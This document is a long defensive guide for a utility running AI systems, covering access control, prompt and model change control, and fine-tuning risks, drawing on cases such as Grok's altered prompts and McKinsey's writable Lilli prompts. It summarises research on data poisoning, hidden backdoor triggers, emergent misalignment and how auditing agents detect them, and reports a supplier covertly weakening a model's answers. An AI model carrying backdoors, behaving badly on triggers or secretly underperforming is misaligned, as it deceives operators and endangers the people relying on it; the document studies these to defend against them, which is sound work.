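In July 2025 the US news organisation ProPublica reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so the engineers could not log in themselves. They described each job to a "digital escort", a US-based worker with a security clearance, who pasted their commands into the system.

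The escorts had the authority to stop a harmful command but often lacked the knowledge to recognise one. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said escorts would not know if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

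Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customers' systems or data, that escorts received specific training, and that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. A former vice president who helped develop the programme said that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Logs help investigators afterwards if someone who understands the commands reads them. The claim of disclosure looks weaker, because ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that the security plan Microsoft gave the department in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers.

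Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the department's cloud systems that July. In September the Pentagon restricted work on its cloud systems to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be "technically qualified" in the systems they supervise. ProPublica reported that suppliers must now log the identities and countries of origin of both the escort and the engineer, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. A law signed in December 2025 codified the restriction, naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, another of its government clouds, but declined to say whether it would keep using escorts.

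It is not publicly known whether anyone exploited the arrangement. The Pentagon opened an investigation but did not answer ProPublica's question about its status in December 2025. Control MA-5 in SP 800-53 already calls for supervisors with "technical competence" when maintenance staff lack the required authorisation, so the demand for qualified escorts was not entirely new. The requirement had evidently not ensured that every escort could judge the work.

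An infrastructure operator can easily create the same problem. Suppose the vendor of the example utility's assistant asks a technician to run a script that will "refresh the index". The technician has the access to run it, but only the vendor's engineer knows what it does. The utility therefore asks for the script and a plain description of it the day before. A platform engineer reads the script, runs it on a test copy, and compares the index before and after. If nobody at the utility can understand the script, the utility pays an independent specialist to review it or asks the vendor for a simpler procedure.

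When the vendor's engineer needs to connect directly, the utility opens an account in that engineer's name for the agreed period. The connection goes through a gateway that reaches only the assistant, and a platform engineer watches the session and can cut it off. The contract requires the vendor to name the countries and subcontractors its engineers work from. An Australian operator will need this information anyway to assess offshore and remote access under section 6A of the enhanced rules.

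The gateway does not control what the vendor does inside its own data centre. If the vendor hosts the model, its staff can change it without logging in to the utility's systems. The utility then has to rely on the contract and on its own tests of the model's answers.

### Recording the session and ending it

The platform records the whole session for supplier connections and actions that need two approvals. A text record of commands is more useful than video because people can search it. It should include the contents of any script, since an investigator would have learned almost nothing from a log entry reading "fix_servers.sh". Recordings can capture passwords and personal information, so SP 800-53 tells organisations to consult lawyers before using them. The engineer in the session should not be able to edit or delete the recording.

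When the two hours are up, the platform withdraws the right and closes the session, but work the engineer has started may continue. A training job that begins five minutes before the deadline may run for two days under its own service account. The approver decides in advance which jobs may continue after a grant expires, and the utility lists those still running when it does. An engineer who needs more time asks again and gives a new reason. If most tasks overrun, the limit is too short and people will start requesting access before they need it.

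### The emergency account

The normal route to privileged access can fail when the operator urgently needs it, because the login service is down or no approver is answering. An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, lets one person act anyway. The example utility keeps two, neither of which depends on the usual login service. Each has its own security key, kept in a sealed envelope in a safe at a different site. A person using one of these accounts can stop the AI systems, restore approved versions and repair accounts, but cannot export data or delete logs.

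NIST uses "emergency account" more narrowly, for an account that administrators create during a crisis and the system later removes automatically. A permanent break-glass account, with credentials kept in a safe, is closer to what NIST calls an infrequently used account, which has no automatic removal date. If an operator applies the removal rule to its break-glass account, the account may no longer exist when it is needed in a crisis.

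A permanent account that is always live adds 8,760 hours of privileged access a year, more than 14 times the total from the 300 grants. Because this access does not expire, the utility has to limit it with the physical key and the sealed envelope instead. Any login sets off an alarm on several people's phones, and someone outside the AI team reviews the session the next working day. The utility then replaces the key. It also tests both accounts every three months and whenever someone who knows the arrangements leaves.

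If engineers open the envelope for the emergency account every month, the normal route to access is probably too slow, and the utility should fix the delay before people start treating the account as a shortcut.

### What stronger insider protection costs

RAND's 2024 study gives the most detailed account of stronger protection. Drawing on interviews with security and AI experts, it defines five levels of security for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Levels 1 and 2 cover good general practice, and RAND warns that level 2 leaves out insiders even though they are among the biggest risks at that stage. Protection against insiders starts at level 3, which requires approval by several people for sensitive actions, fewer people with access, an insider threat programme and two independent layers of security. Level 4 requires four layers and occasional tests of employees' integrity. Level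 5, which RAND judged unachievable at the time, requires eight layers and supervised access for everyone.

RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, but the main trade-off it describes is between security and productivity. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the "low tens", while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests easing the trade-off with restricted interfaces, which let staff use the weights without being able to copy them.

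The follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same scheme to the know-how behind AI models. It finds that level 3 probably fits within a recognisable company structure. Measures at levels 4 and 5, such as government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, would change how an organisation works and might need the government's help.

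Both studies are about theft from leading AI companies, whereas a utility has more to fear from tampering. Some of the measures also depend on the most advanced models being slow to copy because their weights fill terabytes, while a pump predictor may fit on a USB drive. But reducing the number of people with access, requiring approval from several people and regularly comparing systems with an approved configuration also help against tampering, so level 3 is a sensible model for a utility's high-ranked systems. Levels 4 and 5 would be excessive for most utilities.

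If each of the 300 requests takes 15 minutes to write and check, and 60 of them need another half-hour of review, the direct labour totals 105 hours a year, or less than three weeks of one person's time. The utility also needs software, security keys and staff time to narrow every role at the start. Delay is probably the larger continuing burden, because an engineer who is ready to install an update at 6 p.m. may have to wait until morning for the second approval. The utility can shorten the wait with an on-call rota, but it must pay people to be available and make sure they understand the system.

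## Controlling changes to prompts, settings and model versions

An engineer with a named account, two-hour access and a second person's approval can still put a bad prompt into service. Access controls determine who may make a change, and change control covers what happens to it before staff rely on it, including testing and a way to restore the old version if the new one is worse. Software teams have used change control for decades, but people easily leave prompts out because they look like ordinary text.

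### One configuration with one version number

The parts of a model configuration affect one another, so approving them separately is risky. On 16 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, asking for shorter answers. Several weeks of tests had found no harm, but engineers then ran a broader set, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop. They removed the new line on 20 April. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so a reviewer who looked only at that line could not have predicted the effect.

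A prompt can also be a safeguard. In its risk framework, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, lists system prompts among its protections against malicious use, alongside safety training and filters (xAI, 2025). Someone who shortens such a prompt to tidy it up may unknowingly weaken that protection.

The example utility therefore gives its maintenance assistant's whole configuration one version number. "Assistant 41" means one exact prompt, one set of filters, permissions and settings, and one model version. Changing any of them creates "Assistant 42", which has to pass the tests as a whole. The document index changes too often to be versioned this way, so the configuration records only which collections the assistant may read, and the document controllers manage the contents of those collections.

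### Grok's three prompt failures in 2025

xAI's Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, so its failures are unusually well documented. In February 2025, users found a new line in its publicly visible system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed it after users complained. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that the employee had meant to help.

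Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should. That seems generous, because the internal review had failed and outsiders had found the mistake. A utility's prompt has no outside readers to catch such a mistake.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an account of the claim instead, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. Late the next day, xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing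 a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers. It did not name the person or explain how they got past the review.

The July failure was the worst of the three. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated software that prepares Grok's instructions, and the update added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI's engineers then experimented with removing instructions and traced the behaviour to three, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and the others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reader engaged.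 The company deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system, added checks before release and said it would publish the new prompt.

More attentive reviewers might have stopped the February change, but not the one in May, which bypassed them, or the one in July, when the harmful text came from other software. Publishing the prompts did not help in July either. Willison first suspected two lines in the published prompt, but the lines xAI blamed never appeared there. Willison also quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could push other companies' models into such behaviour. If Bicking is right, the same sentence can be safe with one model and dangerous with another, which is another reason to test prompts and models together.

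SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, still has the public collection of Grok prompts it promised, but in September 2026 the latest update was from 18 November 2025. The live prompts have very probably changed since then. Willison had recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, because people forget to update it by hand. An operator can go further and have the live system load its prompt only from the approved copy.

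### The writable prompts at McKinsey

More than 70% of staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use Lilli, an internal assistant that searches the firm's documents and answers questions. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall found that an outsider with no account could read from and write to Lilli's live database. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the same database held the system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten the assistant's instructions without releasing new software. CodeWall does not say that it or anyone else changed them.

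CodeWall told McKinsey about the vulnerability on 1 March, McKinsey closed the exposed routes on 2 March, and CodeWall published its account on 9 March. On 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It said an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said that the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk. McKinsey did not mention the prompts in its published statement.

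As D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, CodeWall sells this kind of testing and did not publish enough detail for outsiders to confirm everything it reported. But CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the account before publication. If so, the claim about the prompts is more credible, though McKinsey has not confirmed it publicly.

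Whether a modified prompt leaves a log trail depends on whether the operator logs writes to the database and compares the live prompt with an approved copy, so CodeWall overstates when it writes that such a change "leaves no log trail". A simpler protection is to store the prompts apart from the conversations. The assistant's service account has to write to the conversation log but only has to read the prompts, so it should have no permission to change them.

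### The change procedure

At the example utility, a change begins with a written proposal in which a technician describes the problem, the new wording, and what colleagues will notice. The proposal also lists what must stay the same, so that testers can check it.

The platform then displays the exact difference between the proposed configuration and the live one. The comparison covers the prompt, filters, permissions, settings and model version, so nobody can hide a new tool permission in a request to change wording. It also has to cover the complete text that reaches the model, because comparing only the prompt file would miss text that other software adds later, as happened with Grok in July.

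A change's risk class is the inventory rank of the most important item it touches, however short the edit. A change that adds the ability to write to another system is always ranked high. The steps below apply to high-ranked changes. Medium-ranked changes skip the limited trial, and low-ranked changes need only the automatic tests and a record.

Next, the platform runs the new configuration against a fixed set of test cases. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to start on systems built for testing, then use more realistic ones that are still separate from the plant, before going into production. For the assistant, each case is a question with a list of things the answer must and must not contain. The safety engineer owns the list, and the people who propose changes cannot edit it. For the pump predictor, the cases are the reliability engineers' private file of past failures.

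A language model's answers vary, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a change is safe. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant omit a certain warning from one answer in five. A single test would miss the fault 80% of the time. Ten independent runs would all miss it about 11% of the time, and 40 would all miss it about once in 7,500 attempts. A small general decline is much harder to detect. On a set of 60 cases, a 3% drop is about two extra wrong answers, which could easily be chance. The utility should use most of its repeat runs on the few cases where a wrong answer could injure someone.

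The approver must be someone other than the author. The safety engineer reviews changes to the assistant's prompt, and sees what changed, the test results and ten pairs of answers from the old and new versions. The pairs matter most because a lost warning is easier to notice by comparing answers than to predict from the wording of an instruction. The platform then signs the approved version, and a platform engineer releases it.

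The release goes to one depot for two weeks while the others keep the old version. A new predictor runs beside the old one for two weeks, but only the old one can raise alarms. Anthropic adopted similar measures after its April problems, including gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have, because at first neither its tests nor its employees' use had reproduced the faults.

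Monitoring works best with one change at a time. Between 4 March and 16 April, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that affected different users on different dates. Together they looked like a vague, general decline, and the company struggled to distinguish early complaints from normal variation in feedback. The utility therefore leaves at least two weeks between high-ranked changes to the same system and, before each trial starts, records what it expects to see.

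The platform keeps the last approved configuration complete and ready to load, so the utility can roll back a bad change. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend maintaining a "known good state" and setting thresholds at which the operator goes back to systems without AI. The utility should practise rollbacks, because they can fail unexpectedly. The vendor may have retired the old model, or notes the assistant saved while running the bad version may still influence its answers.

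### Registries, hashes and signatures

A model registry lists every version of every model, with its origin, test results, approvals and current status, such as "in trial" or "withdrawn". The utility stores complete configurations in its registry, and the live systems load only from there. An investigator can then tell which version was running at any past moment.

The registry also stores a hash for each file. A hash reveals that a file has changed, but it offers little protection if the person who swaps the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this. The signing system signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The assistant should check the signature every time it loads its configuration and refuse to start if the check fails. If Lilli had done this, an attacker without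 the signing key who rewrote a prompt in the database would have stopped the assistant from working but could not have made it follow the new text.

A valid signature proves that the file is unchanged since it was signed and that someone used the right key, but not that the contents are safe. In 2020 attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed the validly signed updates. A model poisoned during training would also pass a signature check.

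A signature also does not prove that a version is current. A saboteur could reload a signed predictor from two years ago that has a known blind spot, so the platform must check that the registry still lists the version as approved. A signature covers only the files included when it was made, so it would not have covered the text that other software added to Grok's instructions. If one platform engineer could use the signing key without a second person, a signature would show only that this engineer vouched for the version. The utility therefore keeps the key in a hardware device that signs only after the approval system has recorded two people's consent.

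### Changes the supplier makes

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so the utility cannot hash or sign its weights. The supplier may put a new version behind the same name, adjust its filters, or alter the software around the model. Two of Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code altered this surrounding software. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other had a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

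None of the three changes affected customers who connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models. A utility that writes its own prompt and calls the model directly therefore relies on fewer parts that a supplier can change, though it has to maintain more itself.

A supplier may also weaken answers on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately made the model's help with building advanced AI less effective, without notifying users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the only disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page document. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the methods included modifying prompts and lightly fine-tuning the model. Anthropic argued that the limit avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. After researchers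 protested, it apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and questions about pumps would probably not have triggered it. But a customer would have struggled to find it by testing, because sixty requests drawn at random would have had less than a 2% chance of including an affected one. Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, openly sent affected requests to a less powerful model. This could still matter to a utility whose security analyst asks about a flaw in a pump controller, particularly if the utility's own software does not pass on the notice of the switch.

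Many suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. The utility should choose a dated version and treat a move to a newer one as a high-ranked change. The contract should require notice before the supplier retires a version, with enough time to run the full procedure. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want vendors to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The filters and other software around the model may still change when the version is fixed, so the utility also runs its most important test questions against the live assistant every night. Where a change without warning would be unacceptable, the safest choice is a model that runs on the utility's own servers.

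### Settings that ordinary users may alter

Technicians will want to adjust the assistant, and most of the changes they ask for are harmless. The example utility lets them choose the language, the units and whether an answer appears as numbered steps, but not the model, the documents the assistant searches, the filters or the tools. A setting is suitable for users to change if it affects only their own answers and the assistant passes the safety tests at every value they can select.

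Answer length is a less obvious case, since Anthropic's experience shows that a request for brevity can lower quality. The utility offers a "short" option only because its tests showed that short answers still include the warnings. It also tests what happens when a technician asks the assistant to remember to skip the warnings, because a saved preference could work like a private edit to the prompt.

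The default value of a setting belongs in the controlled configuration even if users can override it. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level in March, it explained the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed with the default. Anthropic restored the higher level on 7 April after complaints. For the predictor, operators may silence a single alarm for an hour, but the threshold stays under change control.

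### One altered word in the maintenance assistant

The assistant's approved prompt contains the sentence "Begin every answer about work on a pump with the safety warnings for that pump." Technicians complain that the lists of warnings are too long, and one proposes ending the sentence with "for that task" instead. The manual puts its warning about trapped pressure in the chapter on isolating a pump. After this change, the warning appears only in answers about isolation, and a technician who asks how to replace a seal gets only the warnings from the chapter on seals.

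The reason given in the proposal is honest, and the comparison shows one changed word, which looks like a correction. The change is classed as high risk because it alters the prompt, which is a high-ranked item. A utility that classed changes by length would have approved this one with little scrutiny.

The tests reveal the missing warning only if they include questions about the jobs where it is missing. If ten of the 60 cases check for the trapped-pressure warning, but all ten are about isolating a pump, the new version passes every one. It fails if the safety engineer has also included questions about seals, gaskets and sensors. The engineer could approve the sentence after reading it alone, but would probably notice the missing warning when comparing the old and new answers to a question about seals.

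If the change reaches the trial, the technicians are unlikely to report it, because experienced ones already know about trapped pressure and new ones do not know to expect a warning. Counting the warnings is a better check. If 30 of the depot's last 200 answers contained the warning and only eight of the next 200 do, someone should find out why.

The warning could also disappear without any proposal. The table shows which checks would notice, assuming that the tests include the question about seals.

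| How the warning disappears | Signature check | Comparison of the full text sent to the model | Tests before release | Nightly tests of the live assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician proposes the new wording and the approver accepts it | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Someone writes the new wording straight into the prompt store | Catches | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Other software adds the new wording after the assistant loads its prompt | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches |
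| The supplier changes the model, which starts to ignore the original sentence | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |

The nightly tests catch all four, but by then technicians may have relied on the faulty answers for a day. They also use the same list of questions as the pre-release tests, so both miss any problem the list doesn't cover. The count of warnings in real answers does not depend on that list, so it is worth keeping even though it is slow.

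### Slow approval and urgent fixes

A high-ranked change takes about three weeks at the example utility, mostly because of the trial. Some faults need fixing sooner. If the assistant started confusing two pumps with similar names and gave the wrong isolation steps twice a day, technicians would receive 30 dangerous answers over those 15 working days.

Any one authorised person can already return the assistant to its last approved version, so nobody needs to rush out a new prompt. If that version has the same fault, the person can use a pre-tested switch that withholds answers about the two pumps and sends technicians to the printed procedure. The danger ends in minutes, and the repair can then go through the normal steps. xAI noticed Grok's bad answers on the morning of 8 July but did not disable the bot until 3:13 that afternoon. Stopping it before looking for the cause would have prevented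 several hours of harm.

Switching off the predictor is a worse option because 40 pumps depend on it. The utility keeps an urgent change procedure for such cases. An on-call approver and an engineer agree on the fix, run only the safety tests, and release it to one site for an hour before releasing it to the rest. The fix expires after three days unless it has entered the full procedure.

Even an urgent fix should go to one site first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, because it treated such updates as too urgent for the gradual release it used for its main software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had already received it and crashed. An hour's trial on a small group would have prevented most of the crashes while barely reducing protection.

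Long approvals tempt honest people to find a way around them, so the utility should track how long requests wait and how many use the urgent route. If more than about one in ten do, the normal route is probably too slow, and shortening the trial for well-understood changes makes more sense than reprimanding staff. The urgent route also attracts impostors, who can claim, for example, that a pump is about to fail as an excuse for skipping the checks. The on-call approver therefore calls the person back on a number from the staff directory before approving any change.

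## Controlling who may fine-tune a model and on what data

Permission to fine-tune a model or choose its training examples needs stricter control than permission to edit its prompt. Change control works for prompts because a reviewer can read them, but nobody can read the effect of fine-tuning in a model's weights.

People usually test a fine-tuned model instead of reading it, but a model can pass every test and still be dangerous. It may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour.

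A backdoor is also harder to remove than a bad sentence in a prompt, which has no further direct effect once it is deleted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that complete removal of backdoors is still an unsolved problem. The report covers a multi-year programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its teams could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. An operator can go back to an earlier version, provided it knows which version was the last good one.

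### How few bad examples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether a few bad examples lose their effect among thousands of good ones. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Most of the larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

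The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

Another experiment in the same study is closer to what a utility might do. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, plus varying numbers of poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as models tuned on clean data. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger mostly failed to set off the behaviour, so a tester who guessed almost the right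 trigger would probably have noticed nothing.

The figure of 250 comes from training from scratch with one simple behaviour, so it is not a safety threshold. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

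Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten fine-tuning examples to make an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) reliably write code with a serious security flaw. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

All these experiments used language models, and the numbers may not carry over to a model trained on vibration data. A model that predicts pump failures could be easier to poison in one respect, because failures are rare. If only 200 of its 50,000 training records come from the weeks before a failure, someone who relabels 40 of them as normal removes a fifth of its examples of an approaching failure.

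### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas the training data didn't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, a user who complained of boredom might get dangerous advice about medicines.

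On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were harmful or hostile in this way, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters as well as the content. They also produced models that showed this effect only when a trigger word was present.

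Other groups have since found the effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the effect is uneven. The same model may answer one question badly and another well, so a short list of test questions could easily miss the problem.

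A utility is unlikely to train its assistant on sabotaged code, but it might well use ten years of technicians' notes, some of which treat skipped isolation steps as normal practice. Nobody knows whether such notes would have wider effects, since most of the experiments used at least partly synthetic data. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues review, broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. Scattered careless notes would probably make up a much smaller share, but they could still teach the assistant to skip isolation steps.

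Data generated by a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment even after filtering. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes experiments in which researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, although a reviewer would have seen only ordinary numbers in its training data. The effect may depend on the two models having the same architecture, so the operator needs to know which model produced its synthetic data.

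### What audits catch

Since people cannot read the weights, researchers have tried to automate the inspection of fine-tuned models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent access to a fine-tuned model, the original model and the training data, then asked it to score the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes from the research literature and five benign ones. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that raised an alarm, at two false-alarm rates on the benign models.

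| What the auditing agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Individual training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, questions, tailored tests, a summary of the whole data set, and code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless without the training data, because the agent did not know what to ask. An operator that buys a fine-tuned model without seeing its training data faces the same problem. When the agent looked at a few examples at a time, it tended to miss an attack in which only 1% of the examples were bad. The summary of the whole data set helped it find that attack.

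The false-alarm rates are rough estimates, because each comes from 100 audits of only five benign models. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, and the agent sometimes detected this, so some of the false alarms were partly justified.

Suppose one fine-tuned model in 100 is poisoned, and an operator audits models with the full set of tools at the 1% setting. A model that the audit flags has about a 1-in-3 chance of being poisoned, while one that passes still has about a 1-in-225 chance. The audit is worth running, but passing it only roughly halves the risk.

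*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The auditing agent did not see the training data. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. The agent had ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not measure false alarms. The best tool's gains were much smaller on models that had learned from demonstrations, which is how a utility would probably train its assistant. Both studies used auditing models that are now well behind the best, so a current audit may do better.

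Other methods look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner relies on a model repeating parts of its poisoned training data, which does not always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from its own backdoored model and found only one related to the hidden behaviour. Simpler tests that only read a model's outputs do worse still, finding the trigger in 0% to 7% of attempts on six models in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026).

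False alarms can also be a serious problem. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a detector for classification models, which sort inputs into categories, wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models. A predictor that sorts readings into "healthy" and "failing" is a classification model, but the detector's results may not apply to it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a partial exception to the rule that weights are unreadable. Its method uses a few clean fine-tunes to learn what normal changes look like, then compares a suspect model with its base model and ranks the words and word fragments to which the new weights respond unusually strongly. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. IARPA's programme found that weight analysis works much less well on large models, so this result may not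 hold for a commercial assistant.

Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method completely. Both required control over the training process, such as which weights could change, so someone who could only supply examples could not have used them. Mathematicians have shown that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. By contrast, Khilar cites an argument that an inspector with access to the weights should be able to reconstruct a backdoor installed through poisoned data. An operator therefore has good reason to keep the people who choose the data away from the training code.

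### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of an insider disrupting AI training also concerns code. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleges that the intern tampered with a research team's model training in June and July because the intern was unhappy with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). The intern allegedly did this by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

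ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected and denied reports of more than $10 million in damage, according to The Star's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024). These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and no ruling appears to be public.

If the allegations are true, the motive was a grievance at work, as in most of the sabotage cases in the 2005 US study. The job title was also a poor guide to the intern's skill. Yicai Global reported that a paper on image generation with the same intern as first author won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An operator that grants training rights by seniority could badly underestimate what a skilled junior employee can do.

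The alleged interference went on for weeks, even though disrupted training is presumably easier to notice than a backdoor because the models fail to improve. A utility could make such interference harder by running only training code that a second person has approved and by repeating a run from a clean copy when the results are unexpectedly poor.

### What a sample of the data will find

Human review of the training data is a safeguard, but how well it works depends on how many bad examples there are. Suppose a data set has 50,000 examples and a reviewer reads 500 of them, chosen at random. Each bad example has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If there are 250 bad examples, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 92% (1 − 0.99^250).

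The reviewer still has to recognise it. The last column assumes that the reviewer recognises 30% of the bad examples they read.

| Bad examples in 50,000 | Sample of 500 includes at least one | Reviewer recognises at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 53% |
| 25 | 22% | 7% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |

Reading more examples would help, but it takes a lot of time. To have a 92% chance of including at least one of 25 bad examples, the reviewer would have to read about 4,800 examples, which takes 80 hours at one minute each. The original sample of 500 takes a little over eight hours.

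Concentrating review on the riskiest source takes less work. If all 25 bad examples are in one new contractor's batch of 1,000, a random sample of 100 from that batch will include at least one of them about 93% of the time. The utility can do this only if it knows which examples came from which contractor.

For the pump predictor, the utility can do better than sampling because its list of completed repairs is an independent record that the data engineers cannot edit. The maintenance supervisor starts with that list and checks how the two weeks before each failure are labelled in the data set. A program can do most of this in minutes. If a pump's bearing failed on 3 March and the previous two weeks are labelled healthy, someone has to explain why.

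The assistant's training examples have no such answer key, so the utility could have another AI model read all of them and flag suspicious ones for a technician. This may still miss poisoned examples, because the poisoning in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) survived defences that inspect or filter the data. An automated audit also barely distinguished the models trained on the poisoned data from a clean one.

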